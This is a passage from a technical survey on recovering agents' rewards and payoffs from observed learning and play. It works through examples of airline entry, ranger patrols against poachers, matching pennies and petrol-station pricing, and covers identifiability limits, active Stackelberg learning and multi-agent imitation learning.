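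The predicted reward doesn't show how much the learner prefers one action to another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover this information. A learner with two actions who always takes the first has no regret if the rewards are 1 and 0, and none if they are both 0.5. The observer sees the same actions in both cases, so its prediction must be off by at least 0.25 for some action in one of them. Watching for longer doesn't lower this bound. The learner in this proof chose a best action from the start and never explored. A learner who used Hedge would reveal more, but an observer who knows only that regret is low can't assume the learner uses it.

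The other kind of learner chooses noisily, based on its current estimates of the rewards. The inverse temperature $\beta$ is fixed and known. The estimates approach the true rewards fast enough that their total error after $T$ rounds is at most $g(T)$, where $g(T)/T$ goes to zero.

Because this learner never stops making mistakes, the observer can again use their frequencies to work out how costly each one is. The method pools all the actions so far. If $p_t(a)$ is the fraction of earlier rounds in which the learner chose $a$, the observer predicts

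$$R_t(a)=\frac1\beta\Big(\log p_t(a)-\frac1{|A|}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\Big)+\text{constant}.$$

The constant fixes the average reward, which doesn't affect the learner's choices. Pooling failed in matching pennies because the players kept cycling, but here the learner settles down, so the early rounds have less and less effect on the estimate. For example, take two actions worth 1 and 0, and an inverse temperature of 2. If the learner chooses at random for 100 rounds and then knows the rewards exactly, the observer would estimate the difference in reward as about 0.84 after 1,000 rounds and 0.98 after 10,000. Ignoring the first 100 rounds would give a better estimate, but the observer would need to know when the learner had settled.

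The error bound is the sum of two terms, one for the observer's limited sample and one for the learner's mistakes about the rewards. If $g(T)$ grows like $\sqrt T$, the total error grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$, so the average error goes to zero. Both terms contain a factor of $1/\kappa_t$, where $\kappa_t$ is the smallest probability of any action in either the pooled frequencies or the noisy policy for the true rewards. With an inverse temperature of 10 instead of 2, the worse action in the example would have a probability of about 0.00005, and the factor would be at least 22,000. The bound covers only the rounds after the learner has tried every action. With several states, the observer recovers action values rather than rewards, and needs to know their average in each state.

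Few learners are of both kinds. In the example with an inverse temperature of 2, the noisy learner keeps taking the worse action 12% of the time, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open two conjectures about the total KL divergence between the noisy policy for the predicted rewards and the one for the true rewards. The first is that, for a single repeated choice, some method can keep this total to order $\beta\sqrt{|A|T}$. The second is that, with several states, the limit is of order $\beta\sqrt T$ times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. A weaker guarantee follows from their error bound, because if every predicted reward is within $e$ of the true one, the divergence in that round is at most $2\beta e$. The conjectured bounds would mainly remove that guarantee's dependence on the learner's rarest action.

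### Several players adapting to each other

All these methods assume one learner whose environment stays the same. In a game, the best action can change from round to round, so copying the learner's previous action can do badly. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies alternates between heads and tails, and player 1 has learned to match every time. Player 1 wins every round, while either fixed action would break even, so its regret is negative. But someone who copied player 1's previous action would lose every round, because the best action in one round is the worst in the next. The bound of $1+f(T)$ therefore no longer holds.

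*Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extends the method of Jacq and colleagues to players who all make soft policy improvements at the same time. Because the updates are simultaneous, they may not improve a player's return. On day 61 of the matching-pennies cycle, both players show heads 72% of the time, and player 1 wins 0.20 per round on average. If both switched to a soft improvement with an inverse temperature of 1, player 1 would show heads 71% of the time and player 2 would show heads 29% of the time. Player 1 would then lose 0.18 per round on average, even though its new policy was a sensible response to player 2's old one.

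The observer can still use the formula even if the players don't benefit from their updates, because it depends only on how they update. Player 1's new log-odds of heads are 0.89, which is exactly the advantage of heads against player 2's previous policy. But the observer must compare each new policy with the other players' previous policies. An observer who compared the two new policies would wrongly conclude that player 1 wanted to differ from player 2.

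Caliskan and colleagues report a high correlation between inferred and true rewards. From each update, an observer can learn only a player's reward averaged over what the other players were doing at the time, and only up to reward shaping.

An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, try to recover the full payoff rule, which gives every player's payoff for every joint action. They have in mind rules that someone else has set, such as road tolls or an advertising platform's rebates. The observer sees only the actions. Each player keeps a score for each of its actions and updates all of them after every round:

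$$S_i(t+1)=(1-\lambda)\,S_i(t)+\lambda\,u_i\big(\cdot,a_{-i}(t)\big).$$

Here $u_i(\cdot,a_{-i}(t))$ lists what player $i$ would have earned from each action, given what the others did, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the player forgets. The player then chooses noisily according to the scores, with some extra random exploration.

The payoff rule is a neural network. For each round, the algorithm uses the network to calculate the payoff of each action a player could have taken, updates the scores, and calculates how probable the player's next action is given those scores. It then adjusts the network to make the whole recording more probable, accounting for each payoff's effect on all later scores.

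Learning is informative here because players react to each other's individual actions. If $\lambda=1$ in matching pennies, player 1 considers only the last coin it saw. Its log-odds of heads are $2\beta$ after heads and $-2\beta$ after tails, so the observer can work out the advantage of heads against each coin separately. A settled player would reveal only an average of these two advantages. An and Du prove that payoff differences are identifiable if players respond to the others' current actions, as Yu and colleagues assumed for their pseudo-likelihood. An and Du's proof that the estimates converge also assumes independent observations, but successive rounds of learning are not independent.

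As in the Stag Hunt, the observer can't detect a payment that depends only on what the other players do. An auditor could therefore work out how a platform's rule rewards one action over another, but not how much the platform pays anyone in total.

In simulations with four players and five actions each, An and Du recovered the differences in a randomly generated payoff rule more accurately than a method that estimated the payoffs of each joint action separately. For tolls and public goods, a model given the correct formula did best, and DIML came close. With up to 300 players, where each player's payoff depended only on their own action and how many players chose each action, payoff errors stayed very small. But predictions of joint behaviour became less accurate as the number of players grew.

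These players followed the learning rule that the observer assumed. The results were much worse when the observer used wrong settings, such as a wrong inverse temperature, especially for predicting how players with different learning parameters would behave. A wrong inverse temperature may mostly have put the payoffs on the wrong scale, and the error measure would count the full difference in scale as error. Other mismatches would probably be harder to correct. For example, the rule assumes that players know what every alternative action would have earned, but a driver usually knows only how long their own route took.

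An and Du also assume that the payoff rule stays fixed during the recording. If a city raises a toll halfway through and drivers gradually move to the free route, the observer would have to attribute the whole shift to drivers learning about a fixed toll.

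## Airline entry and ranger patrols: how much opponents' play must vary

Suppose rangers patrol a waterhole on half of all nights. Each night a poacher chooses to hunt there or stay at home, and staying at home is worth 0 to him. The table describes two poachers the rangers might face.

| | Payoff if unseen | Payoff if caught | Average with patrols on 50% of nights | Average with patrols on 80% of nights |
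|---|---|---|---|---|
| First poacher | 4 | −2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Second poacher | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Under the current patrols, hunting is worth 1 to either poacher. With an inverse temperature of 1, either would hunt on 73% of nights, so the rangers can't tell which one they face, however long they watch. But if they patrolled on 80% of nights, the first poacher would hunt on 31% of nights and the second on 60%. To predict whether more patrols would work, the rangers have to see how the poacher responds to a different patrol rate.

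Economists face the same problem with firms, but they usually can't change a rival's behaviour, so they have to use whatever variation the data contain. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) work out how much variation economists need.

### Recovering payoffs from choice probabilities

An airline decides every quarter whether to fly a route. Its payoff $u(x,a,b)$ depends on the state $x$, its own action $a$ (1 for flying, 0 for staying out) and its rival's action $b$. An economist uses data to estimate how often the airline flies in each state, the rival's policy $q(b\mid x)$, and the transition law $P(x'\mid x,a,b)$. This method, which goes back to Hotz and Miller in 1993, assumes that the airline chooses noisily and that the economist knows the discount factor and the distribution of the noise.

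The economist can't see $V(x)$, the value of being in state $x$. But the relation between a noisy player's policy and its averaged reward, which Freihaut and Ramponi also use, determines $V$ from the payoffs and the observed probability $p_0(x)$ of staying out. The log-odds of flying are then

$$\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}=\bar u_1(x)-\bar u_0(x)+\gamma\sum_{x'}\big[\bar P_1(x'\mid x)-\bar P_0(x'\mid x)\big]V(x'),$$

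where $\bar u_a$ and $\bar P_a$ are averages over the rival's policy and the inverse temperature is 1. This gives a linear equation in the unknown payoffs for every state, and the economist never has to compute an equilibrium.

### Two separate obstacles

The first obstacle is the continuation value, meaning what the airline expects to earn from next quarter on. Potential shaping changes payoffs and continuation values together and leaves every choice the same. One might hope that a change in the rival's policy would reveal the shaping, since it changes the airline's environment. Liu and Lin prove that it can't if the payoffs are unrestricted, because the same shaping terms cancel under every rival policy as long as $P$ stays the same. The economist needs data from a second transition law, for example from before and after a reform that changes how a quarter of flying affects later demand.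 (Regrouping players worked with a single law because it assumed that each player's intrinsic reward depends only on its own action.)

The second obstacle is that the economist sees only averages over the rival's actions. Suppose the airline also gets a share of the airport's fees, which depends on whether the rival flies but not on what the airline does this quarter. The rival's policy depends on whether the airline flew last quarter, and the economist has seen two such policies.

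| | Airline flew last quarter | Airline stayed out last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fee income if the rival flies | 1.8 | 2 |
| Fee income if the rival stays out | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rival's chance of flying, first policy | 20% | 50% |
| Rival's chance of flying, second policy | 60% | 70% |
| Average fee income, first policy | 1 | 1 |
| Average fee income, second policy | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Under either policy, the airline expects the same fee income in both states, so the income doesn't affect whether it flies. The economist therefore can't detect the fee income from the airline's choices, even with more transition laws. If the rival instead flew 40% of the time in both states, the fee income would average 1.2 after a quarter of flying and 0.8 after a quarter off, which would give the airline an extra reason to fly.

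In a one-shot game, paying a player an amount that depends only on the other players' actions never affects that player's choices, but in a Markov game it can, because the player's current action affects the next state and therefore what the others will do.

### How many rival policies are enough

The fee example also shows how to count the policies needed. With $M$ states and $B$ possible actions of the rival (or combinations of actions, if there are several rivals), a payment of this kind consists of $MB$ numbers. It stays hidden under a given rival policy if its average is the same in all $M$ states, which is $M-1$ conditions. A constant payment always stays hidden. To expose everything else, the economist needs at least

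$$E=\left\lceil\frac{MB-1}{M-1}\right\rceil$$

different rival policies. Liu and Lin prove that this many policies and two transition laws can be enough to determine the payoffs up to a constant, if the policies and laws are suitably chosen.

Their smallest example has two states and two actions each for the player and its rival, so there are eight unknown payoffs and $E=3$. Each rival policy gives one equation per state. Three policies under one transition law give the economist six independent equations, which leave two dimensions of payoffs undetermined, the constant and shaping. A fourth policy under the same law would add two equations but no information. Observing the three policies under a second law as well gives twelve equations, seven of them independent, and leaves only the constant undetermined.

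The number of policies needed grows quickly with the number of rivals. Five rivals that can each be in or out have 32 combinations of actions, and with at least 32 states the economist needs 33 policies. If each rival's presence changes the payoff by its own fixed amount, regardless of the other rivals, seven policies are enough. If only the number of active rivals matters, and each additional one has the same effect, three are enough. Under either restriction, a single transition law can also be enough. But the economist is assuming these restrictions, and they may be wrong. For instance, two rivals in a price war could hurt the airline more than the sum of their separate effects.

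### Why 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 are hardly different

This count assumes that the economist knows all probabilities exactly. A rival that enters with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three environments can supply three independent policies, which is enough in the two-state example. But the airline's behaviour would barely differ between those environments.

The first poacher's payoff is 6 lower when he is caught than when he goes unseen. The rangers can estimate this difference by comparing his log-odds of hunting at two patrol rates, and the estimate is more precise when the rates are further apart. With 1,000 nights at each rate, the standard error is about 0.33 for rates of 50% and 80%, and about 10 for rates of 50% and 51%. The rangers would need about 900 times as many nights at the closer rates to get the same precision.

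Liu and Lin prove a general version. Let $\eta$ measure how widely the rivals' policies vary around a common baseline, and let $d$ be the largest number of rivals whose actions affect the payoff jointly. With $n$ independent observations, the variance of the hardest part of the payoff to measure is at least of order

$$\frac{1}{n\,\eta^{2d}}.$$

With one rival, ten times less variation in its play requires a hundred times as much data. If the payoff depends on a combination of two rivals, the same reduction requires ten thousand times as much. Adding policies within the same narrow range doesn't improve this rate, and neither does adding transition laws.

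The effect of a combination of rivals is hard to measure because rivals in this model decide independently, given the state. Suppose two rivals each enter half the time, so both enter 25% of the time. If each enters 60% of the time instead, both enter 36% of the time. Either change alone would have added 5 percentage points, so the two separate changes account for 10 of the 11 points. Only the remaining point helps the economist distinguish the effect of the combination from the rivals' separate effects.

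The bound applies to the part of the payoff that is hardest to learn, and the economist's question may not depend on that part. But the rangers' question about more patrols depends on the kind of comparison that becomes less reliable when policies are too similar.

### American and Southwest

Liu and Lin checked how much variation there is in data on US domestic flights from 2016 to 2019. The player is American Airlines, the rival is Southwest, and a carrier counts as active on a route in a given quarter if it makes at least twelve departures. The data contain 2,204 route-quarters on 241 routes between large cities. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the route-quarters, so only about a hundred show what American does when Southwest is absent.

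The model has twelve states, each combining the level of demand with whether each carrier was active in the previous quarter, so American has 48 unknown payoffs. Liu and Lin divided the data into six groups by period and route length to get different rival policies. This gave 72 equations, of which 42 were independent. Even ideal data would give only 47 independent equations, because they cannot determine the constant, so the observed behaviour leaves at least five further dimensions of the payoffs undetermined.

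The dimensions that the equations do determine are estimated hardly any better. For the combination of payoffs that the data measure best in each case, the table gives the width of the 95% confidence interval in logits (units of log-odds). American's observed behaviour spans 8.9 logits, enough to turn even odds into odds of about 7,300 to 1.

| Assumption | Payoffs that don't depend on Southwest | Payoffs that depend on Southwest |
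|---|---|---|
| Southwest doesn't affect American's payoff | 0.29 | – |
| No restriction | 9.0 | 52.7 |

An interval 52.7 units wide gives almost no information about how much Southwest's presence matters to American. Narrowing it to 8.9 would take roughly $(52.7/8.9)^2\approx35$ times as much information. The data are compatible with Southwest not mattering at all, but they are too weak to rule out many other possibilities.

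Even these figures are probably too optimistic. The typical combination of state and group contains eight observations, so much of the apparent variation in Southwest's policy is chance. Liu and Lin divided the data in five ways, and in three of them the policies varied no more than chance could explain. The groups also differ in fuel prices and types of route, and if these differences affect American's payoffs, comparing the groups doesn't isolate its response to Southwest. Counting independent equations doesn't detect these problems. In a version with sixty states, where the typical combination of state and group had no observations, 192 of 240 payoff dimensions still counted as identified.

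The usual confidence intervals understate uncertainty because they treat the estimated rival policy as exact. In simulated markets with two rivals, Liu and Lin found that some of the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time, even with 8,000 markets. Their method accounts for the error in the rival's policy, and its intervals came close to 95% coverage with 8,000 markets but fell below 80% in the same game with 500.

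### When players misjudge their rivals

The method also assumes that American knows how often Southwest flies. Liu and Lin cite Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), who study dynamic games in which players' beliefs about each other may be wrong. They assume that some variable affects the rival's behaviour without directly affecting the player's own payoff, which is called an exclusion restriction.

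The rangers' budget could play this role for the poacher. Suppose a small, medium and large budget lead to patrols on 40%, 50% and 80% of nights. If the first poacher knows these rates, hunting is worth 1.6, 1 and −0.8 to him. The second drop in value is three times the first, matching the increases in patrols. If he thinks the large budget pays for patrols on only 60% of nights, hunting seems worth 0.4 to him at that budget, and the two drops are equal. An observer who knows the true patrol rates would notice that the drops don't match the increases in patrols, and could conclude that his beliefs are wrong, provided the budget has no other effect on him.

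Some wrong beliefs would pass this test. If the poacher notices only half of every change, he believes in rates of 45%, 50% and 65%, and values hunting at 1.3, 1 and 0.1. The second drop is again three times the first. The observer then infers that getting caught is 3 worse than going unseen, when the true difference is 6. To rule out such beliefs, the observer needs some situations in which the poacher's beliefs are known to be right.

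### Learning a reward that is good enough to act on

Rangers can vary patrol rates deliberately instead of waiting for them to change. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study an observer who takes part in the game and chooses policies partly to learn. The game is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds after seeing it. Here the rangers lead and the poacher follows, choosing noisily with an inverse temperature that the rangers know.

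The aim is weaker than recovering the exact reward. Let $J(\mu)$ be what the leader earns from policy $\mu$ once the follower has responded to it, and let $\hat\mu$ be the policy that would be best if the inferred reward were correct. Bergerault and colleagues measure the inferred reward by

$$\max_{\mu}J(\mu)-J(\hat\mu),$$

which they call the Stackelberg sub-optimality. A reward is strategically good enough if this loss is small. Unlike the Nash gap, which holds the other player's policy fixed, this measure accounts for the poacher changing his behaviour when the patrols change.

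Even this weaker aim can be impossible to achieve if the leader never changes its policy. Suppose rangers choose between two patrol routes and take the first with probability $q$. They want the poacher to go east, where there are no elephants. One possible poacher values going east over going west by $q-0.5$, and another by $0.5-q$. If the rangers always use $q=0.5$, both poachers go east half the time, so the rangers can't tell them apart however much data they collect. But the best policy is $q=1$ against the first poacher and $q=0$ against the second. With an inverse temperature of 1, the best policy sends the poacher east 62% of the time, and the other poacher's best policy does so 38% of the time. Whatever $q$ the rangers settle on, at least one of the two poachers would go east at least 12 percentage points less often than under the best policy against him. With an inverse temperature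 of 10, the shortfall is at least 49 points. Bergerault and colleagues show that such a pair of followers exists for any fixed policy.

### Choosing the most informative patrols

Their algorithm assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. It starts with a warm-up phase, in which the leader uses a set of policies computed in advance to learn something about every weight. After that, it repeats three steps. It estimates the weights by maximum likelihood from all responses so far, chooses the policy whose next response should be most informative, and observes one response. The second step solves

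$$\max_\mu\ \operatorname{Trace}\big(G^{-1}I_\mu\big),\qquad I_\mu=\beta^2\,\operatorname{Cov}_b\big[\psi_\mu(b)\big].$$

Here $\psi_\mu(b)$ lists the average features of response $b$ under policy $\mu$, and $G$ is the information collected so far. The covariance is large when the follower is about equally likely to choose responses with very different features. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ gives more weight to what the leader knows least about.

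Announcing that there will be no patrols at the waterhole would make the first poacher's choice depend only on the payoff of hunting unseen. But he would then hunt 98% of the time, so a single night would usually reveal little. At a patrol rate that left him undecided, his choice would be less predictable, but it would depend on both payoffs. The algorithm accounts for this trade-off automatically.

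After $K$ adaptively chosen observations, the loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithmic factors and treating the size of the weights and the inverse temperature as fixed. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that there are games in which no algorithm can guarantee an expected loss below

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac dK},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the leader's largest possible reward. In these games, the follower reacts slightly to one of the leader's $d$ actions, and the leader has to find out which one. The two bounds agree on how the loss falls with more data. The paper remarks that they also agree on $d$, but that doesn't seem to follow from the theorem, which leaves a gap of about $\sqrt d$.

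The guarantee also requires a long warm-up, whose length grows exponentially with the inverse temperature times the size of the weights. For the wildlife experiment below, the formula gives about 100,000 responses, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The experiment's results differed little between a version with 50 warm-up responses and one with none, so the formula probably greatly overestimates the warm-up needed.

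### Patrols in Lobéké National Park

The experiment simulates poaching in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, with a benchmark built from recorded elephant movements. The simulation represents the park as a 5 × 5 grid with 23 accessible locations. The rangers choose a probability for each of 23 patrol schedules, and the poacher responds by choosing a location. His reward depends on three features: the value of the location, the share of it that the patrol covers, and the product of the two. With the true weights, full coverage removes two thirds of a location's value to him. The algorithm is given the features but has to learn the weights.

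Bergerault and colleagues compared their method with one that picks a new patrol policy at random each time and one that picks a random policy once and keeps it. Three other methods learned from samples of play at a known equilibrium. During training, the rangers' interests were exactly opposed to the poacher's. After training, the researchers also used each method's inferred reward to plan patrols for ten other objectives, such as protecting particular parts of the park.

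With up to 1,600 observed poacher actions and 50 repetitions, the active method did about as well as the best alternative or better. Its advantage over the methods that learned from a fixed equilibrium was clearer on the new objectives than on the original one, where the best of those methods came close. The impossibility result probably doesn't apply here, because a choice among 23 locations gives 22 equations for only three weights. A single patrol policy can therefore be enough to determine them if it covers some locations more than others. So the experiment shows that well-chosen patrols make learning more efficient, though passive observation might eventually have worked too.

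A second, artificial game shows a larger benefit from the active method. Only one of the leader's $m$ actions affects the follower's reward, and the follower has two responses. If the leader always takes that action, the follower picks the better response 88% of the time. If the leader spreads its choices evenly over 100 actions, the follower does so only 50.5% of the time, and an observer would need a huge number of responses to distinguish this from random choice. The active method quickly found the informative action, while the random methods didn't, and the gap widened as $m$ grew.

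In all these tests, the simulated follower's choices fitted the assumed noise model and depended only on payoffs in the current round. A real poacher who suspected that the rangers were experimenting could stay away from his favourite location until they stopped guarding it. Bergerault and colleagues also measure loss only for the final policy, which leaves out any elephants that may be killed while rangers leave an area unguarded to learn how poachers respond.

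### Why a noisy follower reveals more

A perfectly rational version of the first poacher would hunt only when patrols covered less than two thirds of nights. Rangers could find this threshold quickly by trying a rate, seeing whether he hunts, and halving the remaining range each time. From the threshold, they could infer that his loss when caught is half his gain when unseen, but not the size of either. As in the soccer game, moderate noise in his choices would let them infer the sizes too.

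With many actions, thresholds are also harder to find. A poacher may prefer a location only under a few unusual combinations of patrols, and rangers who never try one of these will never see him there. Bergerault and colleagues credit Wu and co-authors (2022) with showing that, in Stackelberg games, observing a noisy equilibrium is more informative than observing an exact one. According to Bergerault and colleagues, the noise allows learning algorithms whose complexity doesn't grow exponentially with either player's number of actions.

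This only helps if the follower responds to the leader's current policy, which a follower who is still learning may not do.

### Paying players to reveal their payoffs

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, consider players who use any learning rule with low regret. They cite a result showing that, without further assumptions, a leader who can change only its own strategy can't learn such a follower's payoffs unless it knows the details of the follower's learning rule. They show that an observer who can also pay the players can learn their payoffs without knowing those details.

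Suppose a commuter prefers driving to taking the train by 0.6, measured in the same units as the payments. The observer starts by paying 1 for either choice. Whenever the commuter drives, the observer slightly lowers the payment for driving and raises the payment for the train by the same amount. When the commuter takes the train, the observer does the reverse. The average payments approach 0.7 for driving and 1.3 for the train. At those payments the commuter is indifferent, so the difference between them equals the strength of the preference.

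This works because the observer and the commuter are in effect playing a zero-sum game in which the observer tries to minimize the commuter's total reward for a fixed payment budget. If one option stayed better on average, a commuter with low regret would have to choose it most of the time, and the observer would keep cutting the payment for it. The observer's only equilibrium strategy is to set payments that exactly offset the commuter's preferences.

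A simple search for the payment at which the commuter switches wouldn't be reliable. A learner remembers earlier payments and may keep taking the train for a while after it stops being worthwhile. If the learner has so far done much better than any fixed choice would have, it can even behave arbitrarily for a long time and still have low regret.

With several players, the observer also sends signals. To learn hunter 1's payoffs in the Stag Hunt when hunter 2 hunts hare, the observer recommends hare to hunter 2 and pays it 2 for complying. The method scales all payoffs to between 0 and 1, so this payment outweighs anything hunter 2 could gain by hunting stag. The observer then adjusts hunter 1's payments as before, and repeats the process with hunter 2 hunting stag. This gives the observer both payoff differences, including the one that can't be learned from play at the stag equilibrium. The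 signals matter because Zhang and colleagues assume that each player has low regret separately for each signal, so what happened under one signal doesn't distort behaviour under another.

Because the payments have known units, the observer also learns the size of the payoffs, which the methods for noisy players couldn't separate from the inverse temperature. The observer still can't learn any part of a player's payoff that depends only on the other players' actions. Learning all other payoffs to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and polynomial in the number of joint actions. If the players' regret after $T$ rounds can be as large as $C\sqrt T$, every method needs at least $C^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, which is 2,500 for $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the method could be expensive,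 and nobody will want to use it on poachers because it would mean paying them to hunt.

### Recommending actions

A navigation app usually can't pay drivers, but it can suggest routes and see whether drivers follow them. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies what a moderator can learn this way. The moderator announces a probability distribution over joint actions, draws one joint action from it, and privately tells each player its part. A player who knows the distribution can work out what the others have probably been told.

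In a single step of the doorway example, the moderator tells robot 1 to wait. Robot 1 knows that, when it receives this recommendation, robot 2 has also been told to wait with probability $r$. If robot 2 complies, going is worth $5r-2$ to robot 1 and waiting is worth $1-r$, so robot 1 ignores the recommendation when $r>1/2$. The moderator can find this threshold by repeatedly halving its possible range, which takes about ten responses to locate it to within a thousandth. The number of recommendations therefore grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision.

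How much the moderator can learn in total depends on how the players respond. Suppose robot 1 can also back away, which is worth 0.2 whatever robot 2 does. The better of going and waiting is always worth at least 0.5, so a robot that takes the best action never backs away, and the moderator can't learn what backing away is worth. Alanqary and colleagues also consider a noisy player, who may switch to any action at least as good as the recommended one. If this robot is told to go, it sometimes backs away when going is worth at most 0.2, which means $5r-2 \le 0.2$, or $r \le 0.44$. From this second threshold, the moderator can learn how backing away compares with going.

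Alanqary and colleagues show that with noisy players of this kind, the moderator can learn each player's payoffs up to scale and up to a term that depends only on the other players' actions. If players instead take the best action, more payoffs remain possible. Even with noisy players, the method needs recommendations that can change which of two actions is better for a player. If one action is better than another whatever the others do, no recommendation can do this, and the moderator can't learn how the advantage varies with the others' actions.

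The model also assumes that each player expects the others to follow their recommendations. This is a strong assumption while the moderator is experimenting, because players have reason to ignore many of the recommendations. Robot 1 would soon notice that robot 2 often goes when told to wait, and would stop believing the announced distribution. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by paying the other players enough to comply.

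A moderator who only wants players to follow its advice needs to know less. Alanqary and colleagues give an algorithm for which the players' total incentive to ignore the recommendations grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. It works for both kinds of player, including those whose payoffs the moderator can't fully identify.

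## Copying equilibrium play without recovering rewards

An observer who only wants to reproduce good play may not need the players' rewards, because they can fit a policy to the recorded actions. This often works well with a single agent. In a game, however, a policy that matches all the recorded play can still be easy to exploit, because other players may do things that the recorded players never did.

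### Value gap and regret gap

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, use the example of a navigation app that learns to recommend routes by copying an earlier version of itself, the expert. If every driver obeys, the copy only has to serve each driver as well as the expert did. Let $\pi^E$ be the experts' joint policy and $\pi^C$ the copy. The value gap is the most that any player loses from the switch:

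$$\max_i\big[V^i_{\pi^E}-V^i_{\pi^C}\big].$$

If drivers can ignore the recommendations, it also matters how much they would gain by doing so. The regret gap is the most any player could gain by deviating from the copy, minus the most any player could gain by deviating from the experts. For players who act independently, this is the difference between the two Nash gaps, $\mathcal{E}(\pi^C)-\mathcal{E}(\pi^E)$. With a single agent, the value gap and the regret gap are equal.

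The value gap is easy to reduce. A policy cloned from the recordings with an error rate of $\epsilon$ can lose value of order $\epsilon H^2$ over $H$ steps, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where more mistakes follow. Methods that also train the policy in the environment and compare its play with the recordings, such as adversarial imitation, reduce this loss to order $\epsilon H$. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the loss falls from 10 to 0.1, ignoring constants.

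A small regret gap doesn't guarantee a small value gap. If the experts both hunt stag and the copies both hunt hare, nobody has a reason to deviate in either case, but the copies earn 1 each instead of 3. Tang and colleagues prove that the copies are guaranteed to match the experts' behaviour only if the regret gap is zero for every possible reward function.

### A price war that never happens

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each sets a high or a low price every day. The table gives station 1's profit first.

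| | Station 2: high | Station 2: low |
|---|---|---|
| Station 1: high | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Station 1: low | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two states, peace and price war. It starts in peace, and the first low price starts a price war that never ends. The experts charge the high price in peace and the low price in a price war. With a discount factor of 0.9, each earns $2/(1-0.9)=20$. A station that undercut its rival would earn 4 on the first day and 1 a day afterwards, worth $4+0.9\times10=13$ in total, so the experts are at a Nash equilibrium.

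The recordings contain nothing but high prices. A copy that always charges the high price matches them perfectly, and its value gap is zero. But a station that undercuts this copy earns 4 every day, worth 40. The gain from deviating is

$$\underbrace{V^i_{(\hat\pi^i,\pi^{C,-i})}-V^i_{(\hat\pi^i,\pi^{E,-i})}}_{40-13}\;+\;\underbrace{V^i_{(\hat\pi^i,\pi^{E,-i})}-V^i_{\pi^E}}_{13-20}\;+\;\underbrace{V^i_{\pi^E}-V^i_{\pi^C}}_{20-20}\;=\;20.$$

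The last difference is the value gap, and the middle one is the gain from deviating against the experts. The problem comes entirely from the first, which depends on how the experts would have responded to a low price. A copy that chose its price at random in the unfamiliar state would do better, but a player could still gain 6.5 by undercutting it. With a discount factor of 0.99, undercutting gains 200 against the original copy and 51.5 against the random one. Practising in the environment doesn't help, because starting price wars wouldn't show the copy what the experts would do in one.

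Tang and colleagues' counterexample has the same structure. The copy takes the experts' actions in every state the experts visit, yet over $H$ steps its regret is $H-2$, while the experts' regret is zero. But the game in this counterexample is cooperative, so the player who deviates leads both players to rewards that the experts never collected. A large regret gap means a loss for the other player only when the players' interests conflict, as they do at the petrol stations.

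### MALICE and BLADES

To close the regret gap, the copier has to learn what the experts would do after a deviation. Tang and colleagues give one algorithm for recordings that already contain this information and another for when the copier can ask the experts questions.

Both guarantees assume that mistakes are recoverable, meaning that a single wrong action reduces a player's total reward by at most $u$ if everyone except a possible deviator plays like the experts afterwards. At the petrol stations $u$ is large, because one low price reduces the other station's total reward by 11, and by more in longer games.

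If the experts spend at least a fraction $\beta$ of their time in every state, plain cloning has a regret gap of order $\epsilon uH/\beta$, and so do methods that train by interacting with the environment. MALICE instead weights copying errors in each state by how much more often that state would occur after a deviation than in the recordings. It calculates these weights by simulating each possible deviation from the current copy, adjusts the copy to reduce the weighted error under the worst deviation, and repeats. If 1% of the recordings began in a price war, an undercutting station would make that state about 90 times as common, so errors there would count about 90 times as much.

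MALICE's guarantee is of order $\epsilon uH$, without the factor $1/\beta$. The improvement is smaller than it seems because $\epsilon$ is now the weighted error, which can be up to $1/\beta$ times the ordinary error. Weighting changes which mistakes the copier is trained to avoid, but it doesn't add examples of rare states.

BLADES does not require coverage. It plays out every deviation, queries the experts for their actions in each state it reaches, and trains the copy on those actions. Its guarantee is also of order $\epsilon uH$.

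Tang and colleagues call both algorithms efficient and leave practical versions to future work. A deviation specifies an action for each combination of state and recommended action, so with ten states and two actions, each player has about a million possible deviations. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Equilibria from Data* that looping over all of them takes time exponential in the number of states.

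### How well the recordings cover deviations

Tang and colleagues also don't say how many recordings a copier needs. Freihaut and colleagues answer this for cloning in two-player zero-sum games, without requiring the experts to visit every state. Let $d_{\mu,\nu}(s)$ be the discounted share of time that policies $\mu$ and $\nu$ spend in state $s$. The concentrability coefficient compares the states that matter after a deviation with the states in the recordings:

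$$C=\max_{\mu,\,s}\frac{d_{\mu,\nu^E}(s)}{d_{\mu^E,\nu^E}(s)}+\max_{\nu,\,s}\frac{d_{\mu^E,\nu}(s)}{d_{\mu^E,\nu^E}(s)}.$$

Here $\mu$ ranges over the best responses to the copy of player 2, and $\nu$ over the best responses to the copy of player 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the Nash gap of a copy cloned from $N$ recordings is at most

$$C\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,A_{\max}\log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{N}},$$

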